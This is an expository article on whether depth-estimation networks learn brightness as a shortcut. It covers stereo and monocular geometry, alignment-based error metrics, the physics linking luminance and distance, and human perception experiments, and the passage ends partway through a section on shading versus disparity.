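# Brightness as a shortcut in learned depth estimation

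## What depth models predict and what counts as a shortcut

In computer vision, a depth estimation model takes one or more photographs and returns a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. Robots, cars and augmented-reality software use these maps where a dedicated depth sensor would be too expensive or add too much hardware.

Most current models are neural networks that learn from examples how to convert pixels into distances in metres. Training finds a rule that gives low error on those examples, and there may be many such rules. In many photograph collections, bright and dark points tend to lie at different distances, so the network could learn to estimate distance from brightness. That rule fails when switching on a lamp or repainting a wall changes the brightness of a point but not its distance.

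### One image and two images

Monocular depth estimation predicts depth from a single photograph. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), separates metric models, which output depth in real units such as metres, from relative models, whose output is correct only up to an unknown multiplier and often an unknown added constant. A relative depth map can show that a chair is in front of a wall, but not whether the room is three metres deep or thirty.

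A single image does not determine depth. Each pixel records the light that arrived along one ray, but not how far the light travelled. If everything in a room were twice as large and twice as far from the camera, the photograph would be the same. Points can also move along their rays independently of one another without changing the image, which is why a flat print of the room, held up to the lens, can produce the same picture as the room. *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) points out that infinitely many scenes fit any one image. To choose among them, a model needs a prior, which is an assumption about what scenes are usually like. Older methods used hand-made assumptions about shading, perspective, occlusion and defocus. Modern networks learn such depth cues statistically from large training sets.

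The models that estimate depth best from a single image are not always the best at other geometric tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 52 models in their benchmark *SpatialArena* and found a rank correlation of only about 0.5 between a model's score on single-image depth and its score on recovering camera positions from several views. They argue that tasks with several views favor models that can find the same point in different images, whereas single-image tasks favor models with learned expectations about scene layout.

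Stereo matching needs much less guesswork. Two cameras sit side by side and point the same way, and software warps their images so that any scene point falls on the same row in both. (Engineers call this a rectified pair; *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, explains why it reduces the search for a match to a scan along one row.) The horizontal shift between the two positions is the disparity. Suppose a point lies at depth Z and at sideways position X as measured from the left camera, and the cameras stand a distance B apart, the baseline. With focal length f, the point lands at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right. Subtract, and X drops out:

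disparity = f × B / Z, so depth = focal length × baseline / disparity.

*UE5-Forest* (2026), a synthetic set of tree images for drones, simulates a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels and a baseline of 0.063 metres. A trunk 2 metres away therefore shifts by 1,400 × 0.063 / 2 = 44.1 pixels between the two views, and a trunk 20 metres away shifts by only 4.41. If the matching underestimates the shift by a tenth of a pixel, the estimated distance is about 4.5 millimetres too large for the nearer trunk and about 46 centimetres too large for the farther one, so the error is roughly a hundred times larger at ten times the distance. A wider baseline reduces the error at long range, but as the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, it also leaves more points visible to only one camera.

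Brightness matters when the software looks for the match, because it compares patches of pixels. The formula itself does not include brightness. Wong and colleagues list the conditions under which two images fix the depth of a point without any learning: both cameras see the point, the surface around it is smooth and matte, the illumination is constant, and the surface has enough pattern to make the spot distinctive. On a blank wall, every disparity fits equally well. If an edge hides a point from one camera, there is no match to find. In both cases, a stereo network relies on what it learned from other scenes, much as a monocular network does everywhere.

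A trained stereo network may not compute depth geometrically, even though a geometric answer exists. Wong and colleagues added patterns too faint to see to driving images, tuning each pattern to maximise a particular network's error. For a network called PSMNet, the share of pixels with badly wrong disparity rose from 3.27% to 97.33%. AANet, which compares the two images explicitly, held up better but still went from 1.33% to 42.09%. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect. Stronger versions of the attack also corrupted predictions in well-textured regions, where plain matching would have given the answer. These are worst-case images, so the results are weak evidence about performance in ordinary lighting. They do show that stereo networks can learn bad rules even though stereo depth has a formula. For instance, a network that matches points by raw colour would have trouble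 whenever its two cameras expose differently.

### What a pixel's brightness is made of

The luminance of a point is the amount of light that reaches the camera from it. For a matte surface, luminance is, up to a constant, a product of two quantities:

luminance = illumination × reflectance.

Illumination is the light falling on a surface. Reflectance is the share of that light the surface sends back, which is high for white paint and low for black. A photographer's standard grey card reflects 18% of the light, and often has a white back that reflects 90%. If the grey side is in bright light of 1,000 lux, illumination times reflectance is 1,000 × 0.18 = 180. If the white side is in dim light of 200 lux, the product is 200 × 0.90 = 180. The two surfaces have the same pixel value in one photograph, so only their surroundings can help tell them apart.

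In clear air, a matte wall has the same luminance from 2 metres as from 20, because although less of its light enters the lens, that light covers a proportionally smaller patch of the image. Any link between brightness and distance must therefore come from the way light falls on scenes or from the materials that happen to be near and far. Under an overcast sky, for example, the bottom of a crevice receives less light than its rim, so darker points in a small region tend to be deeper (the dark-is-deep rule). In *Deep Learning-based Depth Estimation Methods from Monocular Image and Videos*, Rajapaksha, Sohel and colleagues (2024) count the looseness of this link among the basic difficulties of depth estimation. The same depth map can go with very different colours by day and by night, so a pixel's colour does not directly determine its depth.

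### How a depth map gets its score

The usual measure of error is absolute relative error (AbsRel), which is the absolute difference between predicted and true depth, divided by the true depth and averaged over all pixels. An error of 10 centimetres at a true depth of 1 metre therefore counts the same as an error of 1 metre at 10 metres.

This formula cannot be applied directly to the predictions of relative models, because their units are arbitrary. Evaluators first use scale-and-shift alignment, which fits one multiplier s and one offset t to the whole predicted map to bring it as close as possible to the ground truth. They then compute the error. The simplest version minimizes the sum of squared differences, which gives an exact solution for s and t. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) applies this version to depth maps produced by general image generators.

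Suppose three pixels have true depths of 2, 4 and 9 metres, and a model outputs 1, 2 and 3 for them. The best fit is s = 3.5 and t = −2. Now suppose somebody paints the middle surface black, and the model's output for it rises from 2 to 3.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth (m) | 2 | 4 | 9 | |
| Raw output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.556 |
| Aligned (s = 3.5, t = −2) | 1.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.185 |
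| Raw output, B painted black | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.472 |
| Aligned (s = 2.25, t = −0.25) | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.301 |

The aligned error goes up, as it should. The raw error goes down, but it is meaningless for a relative model. The aligned values of pixels A and C also change, because the fit changed, even though the model's output for those pixels did not. A's aligned value even becomes exactly right.

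The opposite problem arises when a change in lighting scales all the predicted depths equally. If dimming the room changed the raw output from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 4, 6, alignment would halve the multiplier, so the aligned depths would still be 1.5, 5 and 8.5 and the AbsRel would still be 0.185. A model that predicts a more distant scene as the light dims can therefore look stable on an aligned score.

The measured error also depends on how the scale and shift are fitted. Some models output something like disparity, which varies as one over depth. For these, evaluators commonly fit the scale and shift to inverse depth and then convert back to depth. *OpenDepth* (2026), which builds a depth model out of an image editor, does this. Chen and colleagues found that fitting one such model in plain depth instead nearly tripled its AbsRel. They also found that ordinary least squares, which is sensitive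 to a few bad pixels, raised the error of two strong models by 55–59% compared with a fit that limits the influence of outliers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, switching the widely used Depth Anything V2 from a depth fit to a disparity fit lowered its AbsRel from 7.07% to 4.37% on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, but raised it from 7.79% to 19.98% on another set, ETH3D. If one paper reports that brightness changes the error by a few percentage points, that figure can't be compared with a similar one from another paper unless both used the same alignment.

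### Cue or shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They tell of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was odd, because rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that the rats were not using their eyes for the task at all. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour the remarkable colour vision disappeared. (The story reached the authors by word of mouth from a researcher, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a published result.)

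A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in a way that should not matter. Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data cannot expose a shortcut, because that part contains the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures arranged the same way. When position no longer indicated whether a shape was a star or a moon, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position.

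However, a drop in accuracy on new data is not enough to identify a shortcut. SpatialArena reports a best single-image AbsRel of 4.0% on public test sets and 14.2% on its own handheld captures. Some of those captures show dim museum halls, but many also come from cameras tilted by about 50 degrees, and a typical image has far points ten times as distant as its near ones. Some expectation the models learned does not hold for these captures, but the score alone is not enough to tell which one.

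*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that suits numerical predictions like depth. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This nearly describes the brightness shortcut if luminance is the spurious part and perspective, occlusion and the other depth cues are the core part. I think the definition is slightly too narrow, because the correlation between brightness and distance can also change sign. If near things were bright in training and are dark in deployment, luminance is still informative, and a network that kept the old rule would do worse than one that ignored luminance.

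Researchers disagree about whether reading depth from brightness counts as a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no agreed formal definition. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails when the data change, some if its link to the answer is not causal, and some if tiny adversarial changes to the input can break it. Brightness can be a shortcut under the first definition but not the second. A deep crevice is dark because it blocks light from the sky, so the link between depth and brightness is causal, but it fails when someone shines a torch into the crevice.

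Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example that could help defend brightness as a legitimate cue. Tide height and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relation is stable, so a model that predicted tides from night light might do reasonably well. Bell and Wang also find that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalizes, whether a person would use it, and whether it does harm. Brightness has a fair claim to meet the third criterion, since people also use it to judge depth.

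A correlation can occur naturally and still be a shortcut. Cows often stand on grass, but a classifier that relies on detecting grass fails on a cow at the beach. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations world-induced, to distinguish them from those created by careless data collection, and argues that only the task determines which ones are relevant. That seems right, so whether brightness counts as a shortcut depends on where the model has to work. Darkness is a useful depth cue for software that measures tree bark on overcast days, but an unreliable one for a warehouse robot that carries its own lamp.

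One test does not depend on settling this argument. It compares a model's depth predictions for two images of the same scene from the same viewpoint, with identical geometry but different illumination or paint. The true depth is the same in both, so wherever two metric predictions differ, at least one is wrong. For a relative model, a difference shows an error only if a new scale and shift cannot remove it. New lighting also moves shadows and can hide texture in noise, so points that are consistently predicted as farther away when darkened are stronger evidence of a brightness rule than scattered changes. A model that returned the same depth map for every image would pass perfectly, so the test is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

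## Why brightness and distance go together in images

Brightness can fall or rise with distance, depending on the physical cause. Crevices and camera-mounted lamps make farther points darker, while haze, sky and windows make them brighter.

### Crevices and shadows

An overcast sky shines roughly equally from all directions above, so the light reaching a point depends on how much of the sky the point faces. Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information* that a ridge faces most of the sky, while the walls of a crevice hide part of it from the points inside. Those points are therefore darker, and they are also farther from someone looking at the surface, which gives the dark-is-deep rule. Graphics programmers call the effect ambient occlusion and add it to rendered scenes to make them look more solid. Leonardo da Vinci noted that artists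 darken hollows for the same reason.

A long, straight crack with parallel walls shows how quickly the light drops. If half the crack's width is a and its depth is h, the middle of the floor receives a share of the open-sky light equal to

a / √(a² + h²),

ignoring any light that the walls reflect. In a crack 10 centimetres wide, that share is 71% at a depth of 5 centimetres, 45% at 10 and 24% at 20. Only the ratio of depth to width matters. A crack 1 centimetre wide and 1 centimetre deep also has a floor at 45%, so darkness alone gives the depth of a hollow only in proportion to its width.

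In direct sunlight, by contrast, the brightness of a matte surface depends on the angle at which it faces the sun, and a deep patch can face the sun as squarely as a shallow one. Suppose the sun shines on a gently corrugated roof from the left. The left-facing slopes are bright, the right-facing slopes are dark, and the ridges and troughs have about the same intermediate brightness. If the roof's depth varies as sin x, its brightness varies as the slope, cos x, and the product sin x · cos x averages to zero over a full wave. Shading by the sun therefore produces no overall correlation between darkness and depth.

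Cast shadows create a correlation between darkness and distance because they fall more often into hollows than onto the parts that stick out. The correlation can therefore hold on sunny days too.

### A lamp beside the camera

When a lamp is mounted on the camera, moving the camera away from a wall also moves the lamp away. The illumination on the wall falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

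Endoscopes, the thin cameras that doctors pass into the body, are the clearest case. *DeLightMono* (2025) notes that these images contain no ambient light at all, and *LightDepth* (2023) treats the decline in illumination as an indirect sign of depth. *LightNeuS* (2023) gives a formula for the brightness of a pixel at distance t:

pixel value = (L × f × cos θ × g / t²)^(1/γ).

Here L is the lamp's output toward the point, f is how much of the arriving light the surface reflects toward the camera, and θ is the angle between the line of sight and the perpendicular to the surface. The camera's gain is g, and its gamma γ is an exponent that compresses bright values when the camera stores the image. Because of gamma, stored pixel values fall more slowly than the light does. With a typical γ of 2.2, doubling the distance cuts the light to 25% but the pixel value only to about 53%.

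*Automated vision-based assistance tools in bronchoscopy* (2025) uses the decline in brightness with distance to find the deepest part of an airway and to build a 3D model for measuring a narrowing. Estimating distance accurately from brightness requires information about how the lamp spreads its light, so the *EndoMapper dataset of complete calibrated endoscopy procedures* (2022) includes a calibrated light model. This model treats the several small lights at the tip of an endoscope as one virtual spotlight whose beam weakens away from its axis. Without a correction for this weakening, tissue near the edge of the image would appear farther away than it is.

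The remaining ambiguity comes from f and θ. Tissue that reflects half as much light as its surroundings looks as dark as ordinary tissue 1.41 times farther away, since 1.41² is about 2. Ordinary tissue tilted 60 degrees away from the camera looks equally dark, because cos 60° is one half.

Light from a flash or headlights follows the same law, but other light sources weaken the effect of distance on brightness. Suppose a flash delivers 400 lux at 1 metre, 100 at 2 metres and 25 at 4 metres. In a room with an even 100 lux, the totals are 500, 200 and 125, so a surface four times as far away gets a quarter of the light instead of a sixteenth. In daylight of 10,000 lux, the total with the same flash differs by less than 4% between 1 metre and 4 metres. Headlights at night behave more like the endoscope's light, although road signs are an exception because they reflect the light straight back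 toward the car.

### Haze, sky and windows

Haze adds light along the line of sight. Small particles scatter some of the object's own light out of the path to the camera and scatter daylight into it. The standard formula is

I = J · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd)),

where I is the luminance at the camera, J is the luminance the object would have in clear air, A is the luminance of the haze itself, d is the distance and β is the share of light that the air scatters per metre. Take a dark tree with J = 0.2 in haze with A = 0.8 and β = 0.01 per metre. At 50 metres, exp(−0.5) is 0.607, so I = 0.2 × 0.607 + 0.8 × 0.393 = 0.44. At 200 metres, exp(−2) is 0.135, and I = 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.865 = 0.72. The farther tree is brighter.

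As distance grows, an object's apparent luminance moves from its own luminance, J, toward that of the haze, A. Objects darker than the haze therefore brighten, and brighter ones, such as sunlit snow, darken. Most things outdoors are darker than the haze near the horizon, which is why distant hills look pale. Luminance alone does not determine distance, because a value of 0.44 could come from the dark tree at 50 metres or from a grey wall right in front of the camera.

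A β of 0.01 means haze thick enough to call fog, in which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast at 300 metres. On a clear day β might be 0.0002, and the same tree would have a luminance of 0.21 at 50 metres and 0.22 at 200. Haze in clear weather is visible over kilometres but makes almost no difference across a street.

The sky, like haze, links brightness with greater distance, even in clear air. It is usually among the brightest parts of an outdoor photograph, and it lies behind everything else. Indoors, a window has a similar effect by day, since the scene outside is both brighter and farther away than the wall around the glass. The window also lights the room unevenly, so whether brighter means farther or nearer within the room depends on where the camera points. The far end of the floor is brighter than the near end if the camera faces the window, and darker if it faces away.

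### Measurements outdoors

To measure the correlation, researchers need a photograph and a depth map that line up pixel by pixel. Potetz and Lee collected such pairs with a laser scanner. According to *The Southampton-York Natural Scenes (SYNS) dataset* (Adams, Elder and colleagues, 2016), Potetz and Lee's 2003 study used more than 100 outdoor scenes in western Pennsylvania, all recorded in sunny summer weather. Darker pixels tended to be farther away, and Adams and colleagues call the linear correlations between luminance and distance surprisingly strong.

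Theory had predicted the dark-is-deep rule for cloudy days, but Potetz and Lee found it under a cloudless sky with the sun at an angle. They attributed it to shadows in the gaps and hollows of complicated objects.

Potetz and Lee tested this explanation in a follow-up, *Scaling Laws in Natural Scenes and the Inference of 3D Shape*, using 28 patches of scenery, each with a single texture: 12 of statues and building fronts, 8 of rocks and 8 of leaves. For each patch they computed how brightness varies with depth and split the result into two parts. The symmetric part contains the direct link between a point's brightness and its own depth, so it would show the effect of shadowed hollows. The antisymmetric part links brightness to slope, as on the corrugated roof. If sunlight on slopes were the only cause, the symmetric part would be zero. Instead, it was usually the larger of the two, and it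 was negative, especially in foliage.

Potetz and Lee then used both parts, along with a sharp photograph, to sharpen a blurred depth map. The full method achieved 44% of the improvement possible with the best linear filter fitted to the true depth. With only the symmetric part, which they identify with shadows, it achieved 32%, and with only the slope part, 12%. Shadows accounted for 96% of the gain in foliage, 76% in rocky terrain and 35% on statues and buildings.

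These percentages are shares of a small gain. The full method lowered the squared error of the blurred maps by only 2.2% on average, though it helped in 26 of the 28 patches. Some of the remaining error was sensor noise that no method could remove. The patches also made brightness a more reliable cue, because a single texture keeps reflectance nearly constant. An ordinary photograph should be harder because it contains a mix of materials.

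Potetz and Lee found that the depth associated with a given change in brightness shrank roughly in proportion to the size of the detail they examined. They explain this by the width of the crack or hole, since the narrower of two equally dark holes is shallower.

Cooper and Norcia (2015), in *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms*, used 31 scenes from the same laser-scan collection. They labelled each point as bright or dark compared with its immediate surroundings, and as near or far compared with the average distance around it. They computed this average using a blur with a standard deviation of half a degree, about the width of the full moon. Dark points outnumbered bright ones at every relative depth, because natural scenes contain more dark contrast overall, but the ratio of dark to bright points rose from 1.2 at the near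 end to 1.6 at the far end.

Those ratios correspond to a weak cue. If they were simple counts, about 55% of near points and 62% of far points would be darker than their surroundings. Somebody who started with equal numbers of near and far points and picked a dark one would find it to be far 53% of the time. The conversion is rough, since Cooper and Norcia weight each point by the strength of its contrast, but it gives the right order of size. They also made artificial noise images and imposed a correlation of −0.07 between brightness and distance. This reproduced the near-far pattern, even though a correlation of that size explains only half a percent of the variance. (The −0.07 is a setting they chose for the noise, so it should not be read as the correlation in real scenes.)

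Both groups used scans from the same collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be. In *Three-Dimensional Natural Scene Statistics*, Saad, Mittal and colleagues (2012) scanned other scenes and compared random pairs of points. They found that changes in luminance and changes in distance depend on each other more than expected by chance. However, their measure includes any kind of dependence, such as a link between edges in the photograph and edges in the depth map, and they do not report whether the relationship is positive or negative. Their result therefore supports a link between brightness and distance, but not the claim that farther points are darker.

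None of this work includes the sky in its depth statistics, because a laser pulse sent into the sky does not return. Cooper and Norcia averaged only over points with a valid distance, so the measured correlation is more negative than it would be over the whole photograph.

### Why the correlation is local

The material is often the same across an object, so differences in its brightness come mostly from differences in the light reaching it. Between objects, the material changes too. White paint can reflect ten or twenty times as much light as black paint, which is easily a bigger difference than the shadow in a fold makes.

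In the three cases below, one crumpled cloth is about 2 metres away and another is about 5 metres away. Each cloth has a fold 5 centimetres deep that receives half as much light as its outer surface. Only the colours of the cloths differ between the cases.

| | Distance (m) | Illumination | Luminance: near cloth dark (0.2), far cloth pale (0.8) | Luminance: both grey (0.5) | Luminance: near cloth pale (0.8), far cloth dark (0.2) |
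|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cloth, surface | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Near cloth, fold | 2.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Far cloth, surface | 5.00 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Far cloth, fold | 5.05 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Correlation over all four points | | | +0.83 | −0.02 | −0.85 |

In every case, the fold is darker than the surface of its own cloth. But across the whole image, the correlation between brightness and distance can be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending entirely on the dye. Even when the cloths are the same colour, the correlation nearly disappears, because the folds are only 5 centimetres deep and the cloths are 3 metres apart.

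Hibbard and colleagues observed this reversal in scenes that they assembled from 3D scans of natural objects, such as lemons and onions. The farther of two points on the same object tended to be darker, but when they compared whole objects, the farther ones tended to be brighter. The positive correlation between objects probably depends only on which objects happened to be at the back, so another arrangement could reverse it. The negative correlation within objects has a physical cause and should persist if the objects are rearranged.

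Camera-mounted lamps and haze are exceptions to this local relationship. Their effects depend on the full distance from the camera, so they can link brightness to depth across an entire image. Differences in material still make brightness vary at the same depth, but in an endoscope, illumination often varies enough to outweigh them.

### What depth training sets probably contain

A search found no published measurements of the signed correlation between brightness and depth in the usual training sets, whether indoor, driving, synthetic or endoscopic. The nearest result is from *Statistics of RGBD Images* (2016), which fitted a statistical model to small patches of synthetic images with known depth. The model learned that edges in brightness and edges in depth tend to coincide, but only weakly. It learned much more about depth itself, namely that most patches are either flat or contain a single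 edge. This result doesn't show whether the darker side of an edge tends to be the farther one, so the sign of the correlation can only be inferred from the physics.

NYUv2 contains 464 indoor scenes. Light that bounces between walls should darken corners and the spaces under furniture, giving a negative correlation between brightness and distance in small regions. Across whole rooms, the sign of the correlation should depend on where the lamps and windows are. Adams and colleagues note that the type of depth sensor behind NYUv2 is noisier and has lower resolution than a laser scanner, so the narrowest crevices, which are among the darkest, may be missing from its depth maps.

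KITTI is a collection of daytime driving scenes with laser depth measurements. Over the relevant range of about 80 metres, clear air would raise the luminance of the dark tree only from 0.20 to 0.21, so haze should contribute little. The local negative link between brightness and distance should come from gaps in hedges and the spaces under parked cars, which are darker and farther away than their surroundings. Across the whole image, the sign of the link should depend on materials. Distant areas are darker when a pale road lies in front of dark trees, and brighter when dark asphalt lies in front of pale buildings. The sky is bright, but the laser provides no depth there.

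In synthetic datasets, the correlation between darkness and depth depends on the rendering software. A renderer that computes light from the whole sky, or at least computes cast shadows, will make deeper areas darker. A renderer that shades each surface only by its angle to a single, infinitely distant light will not produce this effect, so a network trained on its images would have no dark crevices to learn from.

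The correlation between brightness and distance should be strongest in endoscopy, with brightness falling as distance grows in nearly every frame. For *RealSynCol*, Lena, Milesi and colleagues (2026) rendered 28,130 frames from 10 colon models, using a virtual light that imitates the one on a real colonoscope and depth maps that extend to 200 millimetres. Under the inverse-square law, tissue at 100 millimetres receives a hundredth of the light that equally tilted tissue receives at 10 millimetres, and with a γ of 2.2 its pixel value is about an eighth as high. A network that learned to treat dark tissue as distant would usually be right on such images.

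## How people use brightness to judge depth

People also apply the dark-is-deep rule, at least within a single surface. Applying it everywhere would lead to many mistakes, so psychologists have tested both whether changing brightness alters the depth people see and when people ignore brightness.

### Altered photographs

Cooper and Norcia (2014), in *Perceived Depth in Natural Images Reflects Encoding of Low-Level Luminance Statistics*, made the pixels of photographs brighter or darker in proportion to their distance. Some versions strengthened the tendency for nearer points to be brighter, and others shifted brightness the opposite way. When asked which version gave a better sense of a three-dimensional scene, observers favoured those with brighter near points.

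Cooper and Norcia also reanalysed recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The cells' joint preferences for brightness and disparity matched the combinations that natural scenes should produce. Hibbard and colleagues caution that such tuning may only help the brain encode images efficiently, so it doesn't show that these cells combine the two to estimate depth.

Shading can make a surface look more realistic without making it look deeper. Hibbard and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which Wright and Ledgeway showed people ridged surfaces in stereo, with light and dark stripes added. The surfaces looked more realistic when the stripes fitted the ridges as shading would, but those stripes made the ridges look deeper only at some spacings.

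### A small change in brightness, measured in millimetres

To measure how much depth people perceived, Hibbard and colleagues placed their scanned objects at random in a virtual area 30 centimetres square and marked two points in each scene with small circles. Fifteen observers viewed the scenes, sometimes with one eye and sometimes with both, and adjusted a line on the screen until its length seemed to match the distance between the points in three-dimensional space.

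The experimenters changed the luminance of each pixel according to its position on its own object:

L = L₀ × (1 ± α × (Z − Z_median) / (Z_max − Z_min)).

L₀ is the pixel's original luminance and Z is its distance. The median, maximum and minimum distances are those of the object, and α, which sets the strength of the change, was 0.1. The minus sign strengthens the dark-is-deep correlation by darkening far points, and the plus sign weakens it.

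Suppose the visible side of an onion runs from 48 to 52 centimetres away, with a median of 50. Its farthest point is 2 centimetres beyond the median, and the full range is 4 centimetres, so the fraction is 2/4 = 0.5 and the luminance changes by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If the nearest and farthest points both start at 40 candelas per square metre, they become 42 and 38 in the strengthened version, and 38 and 42 in the weakened one. If the median were not midway, the changes at the two ends would be unequal but would still add up to 10%. The change is far smaller than the difference between white and black paint.

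Even so, observers set longer distances in the strengthened version than in the weakened one (F = 6.93, p = 0.010). Hibbard and colleagues fitted a line to the settings. With one eye, a setting of 2.6 centimetres in the weakened version corresponded to 0.30 + 0.95 × 2.6 = 2.77 centimetres in the strengthened version, an increase of 1.7 millimetres. With both eyes, the increase was about 0.7 millimetres.

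The effect of brightness was significant in the one-eyed test (p = 0.017) but not in the two-eyed test (p = 0.351). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.482), so the experiment leaves open whether using both eyes reduces the effect. The paper's discussion goes further and says that brightness mattered only with one eye.

How widely the result applies across people is also somewhat uncertain. The statistical tests have 89 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to the 90 pairs of points rather than the 15 observers, so they are better evidence about new points than about new viewers. Individually, 7 of the 15 observers showed a significant increase with one eye, and 2 did with both eyes.

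### Changing a whole object

Hibbard and colleagues then brightened or darkened whole objects according to their average distance and asked observers to judge distances between points on different objects. In the strengthened version, this change reversed the correlation between objects, so that farther ones tended to be darker. The change had no detectable effect on the distances people set (p = 0.904).

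This is what one would expect if people attribute an object's overall brightness to its material and any gradual darkening within the object to the lighting.

The comparison is imperfect because the points on different objects were farther apart, averaging 11.7 centimetres compared with 2.6 for points on the same object. Observers also judged these longer distances badly. For every extra centimetre of real separation, they lengthened the line by only 0.34 to 0.53 centimetres, compared with 1.02 to 1.14 for points on the same object. Such rough judgements could hide an effect of a millimetre or two. However, the settings made with one eye went slightly against the dark-is-deep rule, so they don't suggest that an effect was missed.

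The lighting may have made the within-object effect smaller than it would be outdoors. The software lit the scenes with a spotlight from the right and a constant background light that did not weaken inside hollows. Only the altered pixels suggested an overcast sky. Hibbard and colleagues expect that people might rely more on brightness when there are clear signs of diffuse light. They also suggest that a view into a bush or a dense forest, where the farthest points are the darkest, could produce an effect across a whole scene.

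### Two rules for combining brightness with disparity

A viewer with two eyes can check brightness against disparity. Hibbard and colleagues compare two ways of combining them. Under mandatory combination, the viewer always takes a weighted average:

D = |w_d × s_B × B + w_c × s_C × C + w_o × O|.

D is the perceived depth, B is the disparity and C is the luminance contrast, whose sign shows whether the bright parts fall on a bulge or a hollow. The factors s_B and s_C convert disparity and contrast into millimetres of depth. O is the depth from any other cues, and the three weights add up to 1.

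Under consistency-dependent combination, the viewer uses contrast only when it agrees with disparity:

D = |w_d × s_B × B + (1 − w_d) × s_C × C| if B and C have the same sign,

D = |w_d × s_B × B| if they do not.

Here brightness and disparity are the only cues. When they disagree, the viewer attributes the light and dark areas to paint. The disparity weight stays at w_d rather than rising to 1, because the viewer still treats shading as evidence of a flat surface.

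In the example below, disparity alone indicates a depth of 20 millimetres and has a weight of 0.7. There are no other cues.

| Depth indicated by brightness (mm) | Cues agree, either rule (mm) | Cues disagree, mandatory (mm) | Cues disagree, consistency-dependent (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 14 |

The rules lead to different predictions only when the cues disagree. In that case, raising the contrast should make the surface look flatter under mandatory combination but have no effect under consistency-dependent combination.

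Hibbard and colleagues tested these predictions on 19 observers with random-dot stereograms. These are pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which small shifts of the dots create the appearance of a curved surface. The surface had a bump or a dip in the middle. In displays where the dots' luminance varied with depth, the nearer dots were brighter in half and darker in the other half. At the highest contrast, 0.2, luminance ranged from about 40 to 60 candelas per square metre. Observers again set the length of a line, this time to match the depth between the nearest and farthest parts of the surface.

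Perceived depth increased with contrast when brightness agreed with disparity (β = 17.99, p = 0.003), but contrast had no significant effect when they disagreed (β = −0.43, p = 0.89). If the coefficients use the model's units (millimetres of depth, degrees of disparity and raw contrast), raising contrast from 0 to 0.2 added about 3.6 millimetres of perceived depth, and raising disparity from zero to its maximum of 0.31 degrees added about 10 millimetres.

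The flat result in the conflicting displays is the main evidence for the consistency-dependent rule. Mandatory combination predicts that depth would fall there about as steeply as it rose in the agreeing displays, except at the smallest disparities, where brightness could override disparity. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 3.2 for the coefficient of −0.43, so a true value near the −18 that mandatory combination predicts is very unlikely. The effect of disparity was almost the same in both kinds of display (32.41 and 30.92), which fits the assumption that its weight does not change.

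Another possible explanation is that overall contrast and mandatory combination both contributed. Hibbard and colleagues note that raising the overall contrast of a stereogram can increase the depth people see from disparity, even when brightness is unrelated to depth. They reject this as the sole cause because it would have added depth in both kinds of display. But if overall contrast added 9 units everywhere, while mandatory combination added 9 when the cues agreed and subtracted 9 when they disagreed, the totals would be 18 and 0, very close to the measured coefficients. Testing dots with the same range of luminance but no connection between luminance and depth would distinguish this mixture from the simple consistency rule, because under the mixture, perceived depth should rise by 9 units. The mixture is less likely than the consistency rule, since the luminance changes had only a small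 effect on overall contrast, but the published results don't exclude it.

An older experiment supports mandatory combination. Likova and Tyler (2003), in *Peak localization of sparsely sampled luminance patterns*, showed observers scattered vertical bars whose brightness, disparity or both followed a smooth hump, and asked where the peak was. When brightness and disparity indicated equal and opposite depths, the surface looked flat and observers could not find the peak. If observers combined the cues only when they agreed, they would have attributed the brightness to surface colouring and found the peak from disparity. The contrast was 50%, compared with at most 20% in the dot displays, and Hibbard and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference in results. The task also differed, since observers can locate a peak without judging its height.

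### Smooth shading can outweigh disparity

In some displays, people judge depth almost entirely by brightness. Chen and Tyler (2015), in *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients*, showed five observers a smooth pattern of light and dark bands. The researchers shifted the bands between the two eyes' images to indicate a bulge or hollow of varying depth. The observers then adjusted the disparity of a separate dot surface until it looked as deep as the bands.

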